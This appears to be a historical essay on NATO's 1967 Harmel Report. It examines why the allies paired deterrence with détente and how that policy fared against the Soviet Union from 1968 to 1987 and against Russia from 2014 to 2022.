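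The clearest reasoning about the risk of guessing wrong came from outside the Harmel study. In guidance to NATO's military authorities, the Defence Planning Committee, which France had left, judged that Soviet policies were evolving and had become more cautious in Europe, although Soviet leaders had not given up their ultimate aim of spreading their influence throughout the world (NATO, 1967). The committee thought a deliberate attack was unlikely as long as the alliance could retaliate with catastrophic force, but held that the risk "cannot be discounted" because Moscow might come to doubt the allies' unity, determination or ability to resist. It concluded that military planning had to allow for an attack, and that war might also begin by accident or miscalculation.

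The committee hedged by preparing for an attack it considered unlikely. It used its estimate of Soviet intentions to judge what was likely, but based its preparations on its estimate of Soviet capabilities. It therefore wanted NATO ready for a surprise attack, even though rising tension would probably give some warning. Estimates of NATO's warning time ranged from 4 to 15 days if the Warsaw Pact gave up surprise to gather 80 divisions against the central front.

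The committee's guidance protected the allies against trusting the Soviet Union too much, but the committee hardly considered whether NATO's own forces might frighten a Soviet Union that wanted security. It also attributed the change in Soviet policy partly to the Western deterrent. Someone who reasons this way can take Soviet restraint as proof that the deterrent works and Soviet aggression as proof that NATO needs more of it, and then no Soviet behaviour counts as evidence for relaxing. Détente might have reduced the risk of frightening the Soviet Union, but the guidance dealt with forces and budgets and left talks to others.

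### Other reasons for the same formula

Much of the drafting looks like an effort to keep fifteen governments in one alliance after France left the integrated commands. Rynning calls the report pragmatic rather than visionary, and Brosio said afterwards that there was "nothing spectacular in it, nothing unforeseen." Several governments had their own reasons not to provoke Paris. According to the CIA analysts, the West Germans did not want to endanger an alliance that included France, the Scandinavians valued France as a counterweight to Germany, and the British feared for their application to join the Common Market.

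In the November draft, France and the other fourteen members still disagreed on passages that included the references to Soviet military strength. The CIA analysts expected France to win some of these arguments, perhaps most, and thought that in some cases both versions might be dropped. Governments mainly concerned with insuring themselves against the Soviet Union would have been unlikely to let the description of its forces depend on what France would sign.

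Cleveland's telegram is evidence against this. He wrote that in Luxembourg, for the first time in two years, ministers had not needed to spend most of their time "gluing NATO together". Everyone, including the French, considered the quarrel over military withdrawal finished. If the study was meant to help NATO survive that quarrel, it had become much less urgent six months before ministers approved the report. But the meeting nearly ended without a communiqué because France would not join a statement that all the allies sought good relations with every country in the Middle East. The dispute had moved from military commands to political consultation, which was the subject of Spaak's subgroup.

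The CIA memorandum gives equally direct evidence of the wish to keep voters behind NATO, and Bozo's diagnosis of a crisis of legitimacy fits it. By early December the Danes, Canadians and West Germans were determined to get a public document that went beyond the usual communiqué language. According to Hansard (1968), the record of the British Parliament, however, the minister Fred Mulley refused in June 1968 to propose publishing the detailed reports because they were confidential, so voters received the formula without the arguments about Soviet aims.

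With an election approaching, the Italian government wanted to postpone the final version of the report until June 1968 so that a squabble with France would not affect the vote. The Defence Planning Committee expected that the share of national income going to defence would probably not rise above its 1965 level before 1975 and might fall below it. On that forecast, détente could at most slow the decline in defence budgets.

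Macintyre, in *Britain, Germany and the Harmel report*, describes the study as an opportunity for West Germany to reinforce its Ostpolitik, the opening to Eastern Europe, and to make sure the allies treated the German problem as an essential part of any settlement. Brandt also wanted the alliance to reject "discrimination" among its members in the pursuit of détente. When the French objected, he accepted a statement that détente "should be extended for the benefit of all members". His government was divided, since he was keener on contacts with the East than the conservative chancellor, Kurt Kiesinger, was. A NATO endorsement of both defence and détente would therefore have been useful to him at home.

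Several facts count against the idea that Bonn mainly wanted NATO's cover. With strong French support, the West Germans insisted on conducting their Eastern policy bilaterally. They also wanted West Germany, the United States, Britain and France to keep handling the German problem themselves and to consult the other eleven allies once they had proposals. In November they hoped that Brosio would sign the report instead of the ministers, so that they would not have to endorse something that France opposed. A government that badly needed cover would have wanted the ministers' signatures, although Bonn had hardened its position by December. The West Germans also attended to the defence half of the study. NATO's *Future Tasks of the Alliance* lists their proposals for amending Kohler's outline in May and a state secretary's letter on the same work in June.

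The remaining explanation is that smaller members used the study to influence Washington. Harmel was Belgian, and in Kaplan's account the smaller states sought equal rank for defence and détente. They had tried something similar in 1956, when ministers from Canada, Italy and Norway, known as the Three Wise Men, recommended that members consult their allies before adopting policies that would significantly affect the alliance. Rynning adds that the Cuban missile crisis had shown how much the allies' security depended on American decisions. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, promised in 1963 that NATO would be fully involved in détente, but the Europeans still feared that Washington and Moscow would settle matters without them.

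Yet Washington did not need much persuading. In September 1967 officials there wrote that they attached "major importance" to finishing the study quickly (U.S. State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France*, 1967). The CIA analysts counted the United States, Belgium and the Netherlands as the three governments most determined to see it succeed. The Americans had their own interest in Patijn's subject, because they wanted the allies to pay attention to crises outside Europe. This made Europeans wonder how much priority Washington still gave to Europe. Belgium could start the study but could not limit it to the matters that smaller members cared about.

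### How far the explanations exclude one another

Most of these motives could operate together. Because members might leave in 1969, governments had reason both to satisfy France and to win back voters. But they disagreed over who should conduct détente. Norway, Denmark, Britain and Canada wanted NATO to take part in seeking a settlement, while West Germany wanted to deal with the East itself. The Watson–Schütz report accommodated both sides by recommending both kinds of contact.

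The hedging explanation rules out only the claim that beliefs about Moscow did not matter. If all fifteen governments had been sure the Soviet Union was harmless, they would have had trouble defending a military alliance to voters. If all of them had been sure it was about to attack, few would have thought détente a good way to win those voters back. The other motives led to the pairing of deterrence and détente because the allies disagreed about the Soviet Union.

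Disagreement among the governments, however, does not show that any of them was in doubt. Norwegians who were certain of Soviet goodwill and Greeks who were certain of Soviet hostility could have settled on the same text. The Luxembourg statements suggest that several ministers did doubt their own judgment, but the bargaining over the draft suggests that they did not write the text to manage that doubt. The Harmel Report is best understood as a bargain that governments reached for several purposes, with some of them hedging on their own account.

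### Why the motive matters

A homeowner who buys fire insurance only because the bank requires it is still insured, but will probably buy the minimum and may let the policy lapse when the loan is repaid. Likewise, pairing deterrence with détente could protect the allies whatever their reasons for adopting it, provided they kept up both. But their reasons affected how much of each they would consider enough.

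A government that keeps forces to reassure voters can stop keeping them once the voters feel safe, which may be well before Moscow is deterred. The Defence Planning Committee expected that, until 1975, the alliance could keep its capability at roughly the level planned for 1970. It considered the conventional forces on the central front acceptable if NATO made certain improvements. On the flanks, local forces were smaller than those the Warsaw Pact could quickly bring against them, and a calmer public would have been a poor reason to leave them so small.

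Because it needed French agreement, the Special Group proposed no new machinery, which weakened the dialogue track. Its plan for the following years had four parts: policies for a European order, disarmament studies, the defence of exposed areas such as the southeastern flank, and consultation on crises elsewhere. The plan included no regular assessment of what the Soviet Union wanted, although Brosio's questionnaire could have been the start of one. NATO's staff and member governments could still make such assessments, but the plan did not connect them to any decision about the balance between defence and talks, so the allies were more likely to notice a misjudgment late.

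The same wish for unity had one advantage for a hedge, because it made governments alert to the danger that talks would divide them and so weaken deterrence. They had just spent a year bargaining over a text they could all sign. It was still unclear how much they would do about that danger, and the CIA analysts concluded that the real test of the study would be how far the allies carried it out after the December meeting.

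## How the policy fared with the Soviet Union, 1968 to 1987

### The invasion of Czechoslovakia

The Soviet Union gave the allies reason to doubt the Harmel Report soon after they began to carry it out. In the *Final Communiqué of the Ministerial Session of the North Atlantic Council* (1968), issued at Reykjavik in June, NATO ministers invited the Warsaw Pact countries to join them in working toward balanced force cuts. Hopes for détente then ran so high, Brosio recalled in *Time*, "that they tended to put in doubt the very necessity of a common alliance." On the night of 20 August, the Soviet Union and four of its allies invaded Czechoslovakia, where Alexander Dubček's communist government had ended advance censorship and promised freedom of speech.

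In *Political Implications of the Czechoslovakia Crisis* (1968), a confidential draft, NATO's permanent council tried to explain the Soviet invasion. It thought Soviet leaders had feared a free press in Prague, the loss of a Warsaw Pact member, Czechoslovakia's turn toward Western markets, and the spread of reform to East Germany, Poland and Ukraine. It judged that their overriding motive was a "defensive concern" about the erosion of their bloc. Even so, it considered Europe more dangerous than before, because Moscow had wrongly expected a quick change of leaders in Prague and some popular support for it, and might misjudge other countries too. Moscow also had more troops in central Europe and therefore more options.

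The allies knew throughout the summer of 1968 that the Soviet Union might occupy Czechoslovakia, but they learned of the decision only when the troops moved. Many observers had assumed that Moscow would not intervene again as it had in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956. The invasion showed that NATO's military planners had been right not to rely on warning time.

After the invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, the allies changed both their deterrence and détente policies but abandoned neither. By early September they had cancelled or postponed all high-level visits to the five invading countries, cancelled military visits and dropped most cultural events. They also thought it a bad moment for separate disarmament talks with the invaders. But Brosio (1968) told the allies' representatives that students and professors were still travelling, technical meetings were going ahead and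 ordinary trade was continuing. The restrictions did not cover Romania, a Warsaw Pact member that had stayed out of the invasion, because the council wanted to treat such countries better than the invaders.

In a November 1968 communiqué, NATO announced that members taking part in its integrated defence would improve their conventional forces, mobilise reserves faster and strengthen the flanks (NATO, 1968). Some promised additional units. The French foreign minister said that the alliance must continue as long as it seemed necessary, unless East–West relations changed radically. After that, few people expected France to leave in 1969. In the communiqué, ministers also reaffirmed the 1967 policy and continued to study force reductions, although they thought the prospects for these had suffered a severe setback.

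NATO's members returned to diplomacy within eight months of the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968. In April 1969 NATO (1969) offered to explore with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe which issues were suitable for negotiation, and it welcomed American plans for talks on strategic arms, the long-range nuclear weapons that the two superpowers aimed at each other. Soviet troops were still in Czechoslovakia when those talks opened in November, so the invasion had limited consequences for Moscow.

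Moscow had its own reasons for wanting talks. In March 1969 the Warsaw Pact issued the Budapest Appeal, which repeated its call for a European security conference in much milder language. West German planners remarked that their own ministry could have drafted large parts of it. Hakkarainen's *A State of Peace in Europe* attributes the change above all to fighting that month between Soviet and Chinese troops on the Ussuri River. The Soviet Union needed calm in Europe while it faced a possible war with China. NATO's firmness did not prevent the change in tone, but there is little evidence that it caused it.

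A successful hedge needs enough strength, talks that do not weaken that strength, strength that does not undermine the talks, and time to correct course. When the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, NATO met the first condition as far as it applied. The alliance had never promised to defend Czechoslovakia, and its council thought Soviet leaders had seen no significant risk of a clash with the West. The allies also had time to correct course, mainly because the attack was on a country outside the alliance.

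The second condition came under more pressure in Washington than in Brussels. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, the White House planned to announce on 21 August that Johnson would meet the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and that arms talks would begin. Clark Clifford, the defense secretary, had warned in late July that the Soviets might intervene, and had advised Johnson not to rush. A critic in The Foreign Service Journal (2008) blames the "exaggerated restraint" of the American response on Johnson's wish to leave office as a peacemaker. The critic concedes that force was out of the question anyway, so the planned summit can at most have softened the protests. Johnson's attempt to revive the summit in September supports the criticism better, since he made it despite a warning from Charles Bohlen, by then a senior State Department official, that it would seem to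 condone the invasion and undercut American efforts to strengthen NATO. The plan ended only in December, after Richard Nixon, the president-elect, had objected.

### Agreements and a build-up in the 1970s

The Harmel Report set no test of Soviet conduct, but in December 1969 NATO members came close to adopting one. Ministers said they would attach "great weight" to the Eastern response on two matters, access to West Berlin and West Germany's proposals for dealing with East Germany, when judging the prospects for negotiation (NATO, 1969). The response was largely favourable. In 1970 the Soviet Union and West Germany signed a treaty renouncing force, and in 1971 Moscow agreed with Washington, London and Paris on arrangements for access to Berlin. After these agreements, the allies began to move toward the security conference that the Warsaw Pact wanted.

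The conference ended in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which 35 states signed. In 1969 the ministers had insisted that no conference should "ratify the present division of Europe". Critics thought the Final Act did so, because the signatories declared existing frontiers inviolable. But the West Germans had secured a clause allowing peaceful changes of frontier by agreement, and the West obtained commitments on human rights and contacts between people. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague later demanded that their governments keep those promises. Soviet leaders had wanted recognition of the postwar borders and seem to have underestimated the effect of the commitments they accepted in return.

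The force reduction talks opened in Vienna in 1973 and ended in 1989 without an agreement. NATO wanted adequately verified cuts to a common level for both alliances, which meant larger cuts in the East because the Warsaw Pact had more troops. The two sides could not agree on how many soldiers the Pact had. Yet the talks, part of the policy's dialogue track, helped to preserve Western strength. Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, had been pressing to halve the American force in Europe, and the prospect of negotiated reductions gave his opponents a reason to reject unilateral ones.

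Strategic arms were harder. In his 1969 speech at NATO's twentieth-anniversary meeting, published by the Nixon Foundation as *Address at the Commemorative Session North Atlantic Council*, Nixon supported talks but warned that détente needed political content to keep it from "becoming delusion". He also told the allies that such talks implied a military relationship far different from that of 1949, when the United States had a large nuclear advantage. SALT, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, produced two agreements in May 1972. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the first restricted missile defences, and the second, which was to last five years, capped the number of long-range missiles on land and in submarines.

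The caps limited launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. The United States had begun putting several warheads on its missiles in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s with larger missiles that could carry more weight. The Soviet Union also expanded its navy, modernised its forces in Europe and, from about 1976, deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe.

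American critics considered this proof that détente had weakened the West. Senator Henry Jackson objected that the 1972 caps gave the Soviet Union more launchers. Paul Nitze made the most detailed argument. He had left the American negotiating team in 1974 and later helped found the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for higher military spending. He thought that once Soviet missiles were accurate enough, Moscow could destroy most American land-based missiles with only part of its force. A president would then have to either yield or attack Soviet cities, which would lead the Soviet Union to destroy American cities. Soviet leaders who understood this could press harder in a crisis without firing anything. Other critics pointed to Soviet interventions in Angola and Ethiopia, and argued that talk of relaxation had made voters unwilling to pay for defence.

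American military spending fell by roughly a third in real terms between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s, but most of that decline followed from the withdrawal from Vietnam and would probably have happened without SALT. The 1972 caps also excluded bombers, where the United States was ahead, and its lead in warheads lasted for years. Nitze's scenario required Soviet leaders to trust an untested attack on hundreds of hardened silos and to assume that American submarines would not retaliate. The critics had a stronger case against the agreements themselves, which neither stopped the build-up nor gave Washington a means to stop it.

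The evidence from the 1970s on the second condition is therefore mixed. Talks made the decline in Western effort easier to justify, but did not cause most of it. The allies were also slow to react. Only in 1977 and 1978, a decade after the Harmel Report, did they agree to aim for real increases in defence spending of 3 percent a year, and many then missed the target.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, the last large agreement of the period, in June 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to stop considering the treaty. Both governments still promised to observe it, according to a State Department history reposted by Time.Graphics (2018), and Ronald Reagan, who had attacked the treaty in his 1980 campaign, agreed to abide by it until it expired at the end of 1985.

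### Missiles and an offer to remove them

The SS-20 exposed a weakness in flexible response, which relied on the threat that NATO would escalate in steps. The superpowers had accepted parity in strategic weapons, which made an American strike on Soviet territory less believable, and NATO had few modern weapons between short-range nuclear arms and the American strategic force. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, raised the problem publicly in 1977. The British government told Parliament that NATO's own intermediate-range forces were growing older and more vulnerable while the Soviets deployed SS-20s and Backfire bombers (Hansard, 1979).

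On 12 December 1979 NATO ministers chose what they called "two parallel and complementary approaches", almost the wording of 1967. The United States would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missile launchers and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe, 572 in all, each missile with one warhead, and would offer to negotiate limits on such weapons on both sides. NATO's *Special Meeting of Foreign and Defence Ministers* (1979) adds that Washington would withdraw 1,000 nuclear warheads from Europe. Most were ageing, so withdrawing them carried little risk for NATO and therefore gave Moscow little reason to trust it.

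The new missiles would not be ready until late 1983, so the allies had a deadline for the talks to produce results, which the 1967 ministers had avoided setting. The arrangement differed from an ordinary hedge because NATO was offering to give up part of its strength. But NATO asked for equivalent Soviet cuts in return, so the deal would preserve the balance of forces that the Harmel Report had set as its standard.

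Moscow at first refused to negotiate. A press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, quotes Leonid Zamyatin, a senior Communist Party official, reaffirming that NATO's decision had destroyed the basis for talks. The refusal lasted about seven months, until Schmidt went to Moscow in the summer of 1980 and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, agreed to negotiate.

Formal talks began in late 1981. Reagan proposed that NATO cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all of its own in the same class. Many Europeans, and some in his administration, thought Moscow was bound to reject the offer, since it would have had to destroy missiles it had already deployed in exchange for missiles NATO had not yet deployed. The Soviets wanted British and French missiles counted too. In 1982 Nitze, now the American negotiator, worked out a compromise with his Soviet counterpart on a walk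 in the woods near Geneva, but both governments rejected it.

Meanwhile, hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated against the missiles in Bonn, London, The Hague and other cities. Schmidt lost office in 1982, and his own Social Democrats voted against deployment the following year. The offer to negotiate was important because it let governments tell voters that they had tried diplomacy. It may well have kept West Germany from abandoning deployment, though nobody can know what would have happened without it. In November 1983 the West German parliament approved the missiles, the first of them arrived, and the Soviet delegation walked out.

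### The war scare and the Washington Statement

The third condition, that strength must not defeat the talks, came closest to failing in 1983. Since 1981, under an operation known as RYAN, Soviet intelligence had been telling officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. The Pershing II missile increased that fear because it could strike the western Soviet Union within minutes. American officials said it could not reach Moscow, but Soviet planners did not believe them. In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced research into missile defence. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people.

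That November NATO staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Historians and officials have disagreed about how frightened Soviet leaders were. American intelligence analysts concluded in 1984 that those leaders had not expected an imminent war, but a presidential advisory board reviewed the evidence in 1990 and thought the danger had been greater. Some historians side with the analysts because nobody has found a record of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, discussing the exercise at the time. Even if they are right, the Soviet Union and the United States had stopped their nuclear arms talks in Geneva while Soviet spies were counting lighted windows in Western ministries.

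Within weeks of the walkout, the Belgian foreign minister, Leo Tindemans, proposed a new look at East–West relations, and the council worked on it from January to May 1984. Governments again disagreed about what détente had achieved. In the Washington Statement of 31 May they complained that the Soviet Union had answered Western restraint with a massive military build-up, but they reaffirmed the 1967 pairing of deterrence and détente and offered a more constructive dialogue. Reagan had already taken a more conciliatory line in a speech on 16 January.

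Like the Harmel Report, the statement was a bargain among allies and partly a message to their own voters. It proposed little that was new to Moscow, and no one has shown that it changed a Soviet decision. It was useful because it kept a position that the Soviets could return to. According to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, US Secretary of State George Shultz and Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko agreed in January 1985 to resume the talks. The Americans described these as a continuation of the earlier talks, while the Soviets called them new.

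Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. Over the next two years he dropped the demand to count British and French missiles, stopped making a deal depend on limits to American missile defence, and accepted the elimination of shorter-range missiles. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. The treaty covered ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001).

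Inspectors from each side watched the other destroy its missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846, according to the American inspection agency's figures, published by the Federation of American Scientists. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* gives the same total of 2,692. The Soviet missiles included all 654 of the country's SS-20s. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* records that the last of these was destroyed in May 1991.

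### What the archives show about Soviet aims

Soviet and East European documents that became available to historians after 1991 largely support NATO's reading of the 1968 invasion. The council had guessed that Moscow took the final decision no earlier than the weekend of 16–18 August. The Politburo did so on 17 August, and the fears the council had listed, including unrest in Ukraine, appear throughout its records.

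Warsaw Pact war plans found in Prague, Berlin and Warsaw provided for fast offensives deep into Western Europe with heavy use of nuclear weapons. Their scenarios generally began with a NATO attack, and researchers have found no plan for an unprovoked invasion. The plans would look the same whether Soviet leaders never wanted such a war or were deterred by the losses NATO could inflict. Many of the most important Soviet military files remain closed.

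The records on Soviet intervention elsewhere are more informative. In March 1979 the Politburo refused an Afghan request for troops. It reversed itself on 12 December, the day of NATO's missile decision, because it feared that Afghanistan's new leader would turn to the United States. Some historians think worsening relations with the West had removed a reason for restraint, although the leaders most responsible had been moving toward intervention before NATO's ministers met. Two years later, when the independent trade union Solidarity was challenging communist rule in Poland, KGB head Yuri Andropov argued in the Politburo against sending troops, citing the burden of Western sanctions. This is some of the best evidence that ties with the West had given Moscow something to lose, though restraint was easier because the Polish government was about to impose martial law itself.

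Soviet leaders also cheated on arms control treaties. They built a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention that banned such weapons, and a radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences, as Moscow admitted in 1989. A rival seeking only security might have built the radar out of fear. The biological weapons programme is harder to excuse, particularly as the United States had already renounced its own. Together, these records suggest a rival that was both insecure and willing to exploit an opening, the combination that Glaser said the simpler models leave out.

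Western estimates of the Soviet threat were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. In the 1960s American intelligence underestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would build, which gave its critics a strong argument. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, the director of the CIA, let panels of outside experts challenge the agency's work using the same data. The best-known panel, Team B, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the agency had wrongly assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans, and that those leaders wanted superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war.

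Pipes had a point about method, since Soviet doctrine did differ from American theories of deterrence. But many of the panel's specific judgments were wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was less than half that. When the panel found no sign of a new kind of submarine-detection system, it suggested that the Soviets might have one that nobody had noticed, a kind of reasoning that makes a hostile estimate almost impossible to correct.

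An internal review later found that the CIA's regular estimates had also overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s. Only in 1983 did the agency conclude that growth in Soviet military spending had slowed since 1976, a period when critics of détente were warning of an accelerating build-up. In the early 1990s American researchers interviewed former Soviet officers and officials and found that Washington had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how far fear of nuclear war restrained the leadership. Those interviewed had reason to present their old government favourably, but their account agrees with most of the documents.

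NATO had guarded most carefully against trusting the Soviet Union too much, but its more harmful mistake may have been failing to see how frightened Soviet leaders were. The dialogue track was at its weakest in 1983, when such a mistake could have done the most harm.

### Why the missile talks succeeded

Supporters of the 1979 decision point out that in 1987 the Soviets accepted something close to the offer they had rejected in 1981. The American missiles had arrived in the meantime, so the Soviets now had something to gain by trading. The Soviet walkout also failed to stop the deployment. The Soviets returned to the talks under Konstantin Chernenko, before Gorbachev took office, which suggests that Western persistence had some effect of its own.

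The terms of the 1987 INF Treaty are harder to explain by the American missile deployment, since Andropov and Chernenko faced the same missiles and offered nothing comparable. Gorbachev had come to think that security had to be mutual and that the SS-20 had been a blunder. In December 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 Soviet troops without asking for anything in return, so he might have given up the SS-20s for less. But he also had to persuade a sceptical military, and the destruction of American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes gave him a good argument.

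Soviet economic decline also played a part. Growth had been slowing since the 1970s, and the collapse in oil prices in 1986 cut export earnings. These problems help explain why Gorbachev wanted calmer relations and lower military spending. They do less to explain the INF Treaty, because the missiles were already built and cost little to keep. The economy had also been doing badly under his predecessors, who had not changed course.

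No case from these years shows what deterrence or détente would have achieved alone. The allies leaned toward dialogue in the early 1970s and toward strength in the early 1980s, but comparing the two periods proves little because leaders, weapons and economic conditions had changed. Even in 1983, when Washington came closest to relying on strength alone, its negotiators were still in Geneva when the Soviets left.

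## How the policy fared with Russia, 2014 to 2022

Vladimir Putin's Russia is a harder test of the Harmel Report's policy than the Cold War, which is a fairly easy one because it ended with large Soviet concessions. NATO paired deterrence with dialogue for eight years after Russia first seized Ukrainian territory, but in February 2022 Russia sent its army toward Kyiv.

### What NATO did after Crimea

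Russian troops took control of Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula in the Black Sea, in February 2014, and Russia annexed it the next month. Moscow then armed and reinforced separatists in the Donbas, Ukraine's industrial east. In April NATO suspended all practical cooperation with Russia. The NATO–Russia Council, a forum the two sides had set up in 2002, met in June and did not meet again for almost two years.

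At a summit in Wales that September, members spending less than 2 percent of GDP on defence promised to move toward that level within a decade. The allies also created a force of up to 5,000 soldiers that could start moving within two to three days. *Entspannung braucht Abschreckung* (Major and Mölling 2017) points out that this still left few allied troops in the eastern member states.

The allies went further in July 2016, when NATO's *Warsaw Summit Communiqué* (2016) announced four multinational battlegroups, led by Britain in Estonia, Canada in Latvia, Germany in Lithuania and the United States in Poland. Each would have 800 to 1,000 soldiers, far too few to stop a Russian invasion. But an attacker would be fighting several allies from the first day, which would trigger "an immediate Allied response".

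The leaders added that deterrence "has to be complemented by meaningful dialogue" and that the dialogue would not come at the expense of defence. They wanted talks to prevent misunderstandings and accidental escalation. A return to partnership would depend on "a clear, constructive change in Russia's actions". The Harmel Report had included no such test of the rival's conduct. But the test determined only how friendly NATO would be, and the allies set no rule for how much they would strengthen their defences if Russia kept failing it.

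Jens Stoltenberg, NATO's secretary general, came close to the wording of 1967 when he told reporters that there was "no contradiction between strong defense and deterrence and political dialogue" (The Moscow Times, 2016). As in 1967, pairing the two also settled a disagreement among allies. The Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Warsaw Summit* describes tension between eastern members, who felt most threatened by Russia, and countries such as Germany with long-standing ties to Russia.

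The NATO–Russia Council met ten times between April 2016 and July 2019 but achieved little in practice. According to the Berlin Policy Journal, one discussion led experts from the Baltic Sea states to recommend measures for safer flying over the Baltic. After July 2019, Russia did not accept NATO's offers of another meeting. In October 2021, NATO expelled eight members of the Russian mission as undeclared intelligence officers, and Russia suspended the mission's work.

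Defence spending rose slowly. Three allies (the United States, Britain and Greece) met the 2 percent guideline in 2014, and five met it by the Warsaw summit. In June 2022, NATO (2022) estimated that nine would meet it that year, but later figures in NATO (2023) show that only seven did, as Croatia and Slovakia fell short. The four that had not met it in 2014 were the countries that hosted the battlegroups.

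| Ally | Defence spending in 2014 (% of GDP) | Defence spending in 2022 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 1.93 | 2.16 |
| Latvia | 0.94 | 2.08 |
| Lithuania | 0.88 | 2.47 |
| Poland | 1.88 | 2.40 |
| France | 1.82 | 1.88 |
| Germany | 1.19 | 1.49 |
| Italy | 1.14 | 1.51 |
| Spain | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| All European allies and Canada | 1.43 | 1.65 |

These shares understate the change, because economies were growing too. Germany's spending rose by 37 percent after inflation. The European allies and Canada together raised theirs by about 3.5 percent a year, more than NATO's late-1970s target of 3 percent, though they started from a very low level.

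### Calls to revive the Harmel Report

Several writers thought NATO was neglecting one half of the 1967 formula, but they disagreed about which. Kühn (2015), in *Deter and Engage*, called for a "Harmel 2.0" because he thought the response to Crimea relied almost entirely on power and could start an arms race. He wanted conventional forces to reassure the eastern allies, no change in nuclear posture, renewed arms control, a pause in NATO's enlargement and lower expectations of changing Russia from within. He also thought it crucial to protect the allies where they were economically vulnerable.

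Major and Mölling argued that a revived approach would work only if the allies adapted both deterrence and dialogue to new threats such as cyberattacks, coordinated the two, and got Russia to return to the dialogue. They saw little sign that Russia was willing. They also noted that NATO's conventional forces in the east were weaker than Russia's.

Interest in the report peaked around its fiftieth anniversary in December 2017, when Stoltenberg (2017) called it "currently relevant" in *Introductory remarks*. The Berlin Policy Journal essay recommended a reformed command structure, faster reinforcement and more money for missing capabilities, as well as regular council meetings and working lines of communication between the two militaries. Lieutenant Colonel Tobias Aust argued in a prize-winning paper, presented by the NATO Defense College's *New Research Division Publication* (2018), that the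 double track of deterrence and dialogue could guide the alliance's next strategic concept, the document that sets out its overall purpose, especially in its political strategy toward Russia. An article published by the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, warned that favouring deterrence over dialogue might make Russia more hostile, but opposed lifting sanctions without Russian concessions.

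Most of these recommendations concerned how to run the two tracks, and few dealt with what NATO should do if Russia was only waiting for a better opportunity, the possibility that mattered most in the end. Aust's proposal also had to wait, because the 2010 strategic concept, in which the allies had hoped for "a true strategic partnership" with Russia, stayed in force until 2022.

### The winter talks and the invasion

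Russia massed troops around Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and again that autumn. On 17 December it published two draft treaties, one with the United States and one with NATO. They would have barred any further NATO enlargement, including to Ukraine. They would also have required the allies to withdraw the battlegroups and return their forces to where they had stood in May 1997, before any former Warsaw Pact country had joined.

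American and Russian officials met in Geneva on 10 January 2022, and the NATO–Russia Council met two days later, for the first time in two and a half years. The allies refused to give Russia a veto over membership but offered talks on missiles, military exercises and transparency. In its written reply, the United States offered to discuss ways for Russia to confirm that American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland held no Tomahawk cruise missiles, if Russia opened two of its own missile bases in return. The offer addressed a fear Russian officials had raised for years. Meanwhile, the United States moved about 3,000 troops to Germany, Poland and Romania, so NATO pursued both deterrence and détente until Russia invaded Ukraine.

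Moscow called the answers inadequate and invaded on 24 February. Washington had warned of an invasion for weeks and, unusually, had published its intelligence. The French and German governments saw much of the same evidence but doubted it. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the attack began and had to leave by road.

Russia may have been both insecure and greedy, in Glaser's sense, but greed seems to have been decisive on Ukraine. Some critics of NATO blame the war on its enlargement, which would mean that the allies had frightened a rival seeking security. Russia's demands of December 2021 partly fit that explanation, but other evidence fits it poorly. NATO had promised Ukraine eventual membership in 2008 but never gave it a date or a plan, so something close to Kühn's pause already applied to Ukraine. In July 2021 Putin published an essay arguing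 that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, a claim that no limit on NATO's forces could have satisfied. When Finland joined in 2023, adding more than 1,300 kilometres to the alliance's border with Russia, Moscow kept moving troops away from that border to fight in Ukraine.

NATO's military response was fast. Stoltenberg said that NATO activated its defence plans within hours, put 40,000 troops under its own command and doubled the battlegroups from four to eight (Central European Times, *Poland, Baltic states meet NATO’s 2% target*, 2023). In June 2022 the allies adopted a new Strategic Concept that called Russia "the most significant and direct threat" to their security and no longer a partner. They still wanted to keep communication channels open to prevent escalation, and Colbourn (2023) notes that they kept the old combination of defence, arms control and political dialogue as the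 basis of strategic stability. After the war began, Boswinkel and van Hooft also recommended revamping the dual-track approach rather than dropping it.

### Whether dialogue made the allies complacent

The NATO–Russia Council is unlikely to have caused the failure to prevent the invasion. One explanation for that failure is that talking to Russia persuaded Western governments that they could manage it, so they did not prepare. But the council met rarely, its members mostly disagreed, and allied defence spending grew throughout. All the allies took part in the council, yet the four host countries reached 2 percent of GDP on defence while Germany, Italy and Spain fell far short. Each country's distance from Russia and its government's existing beliefs about Russia explain that difference better than the meetings do.

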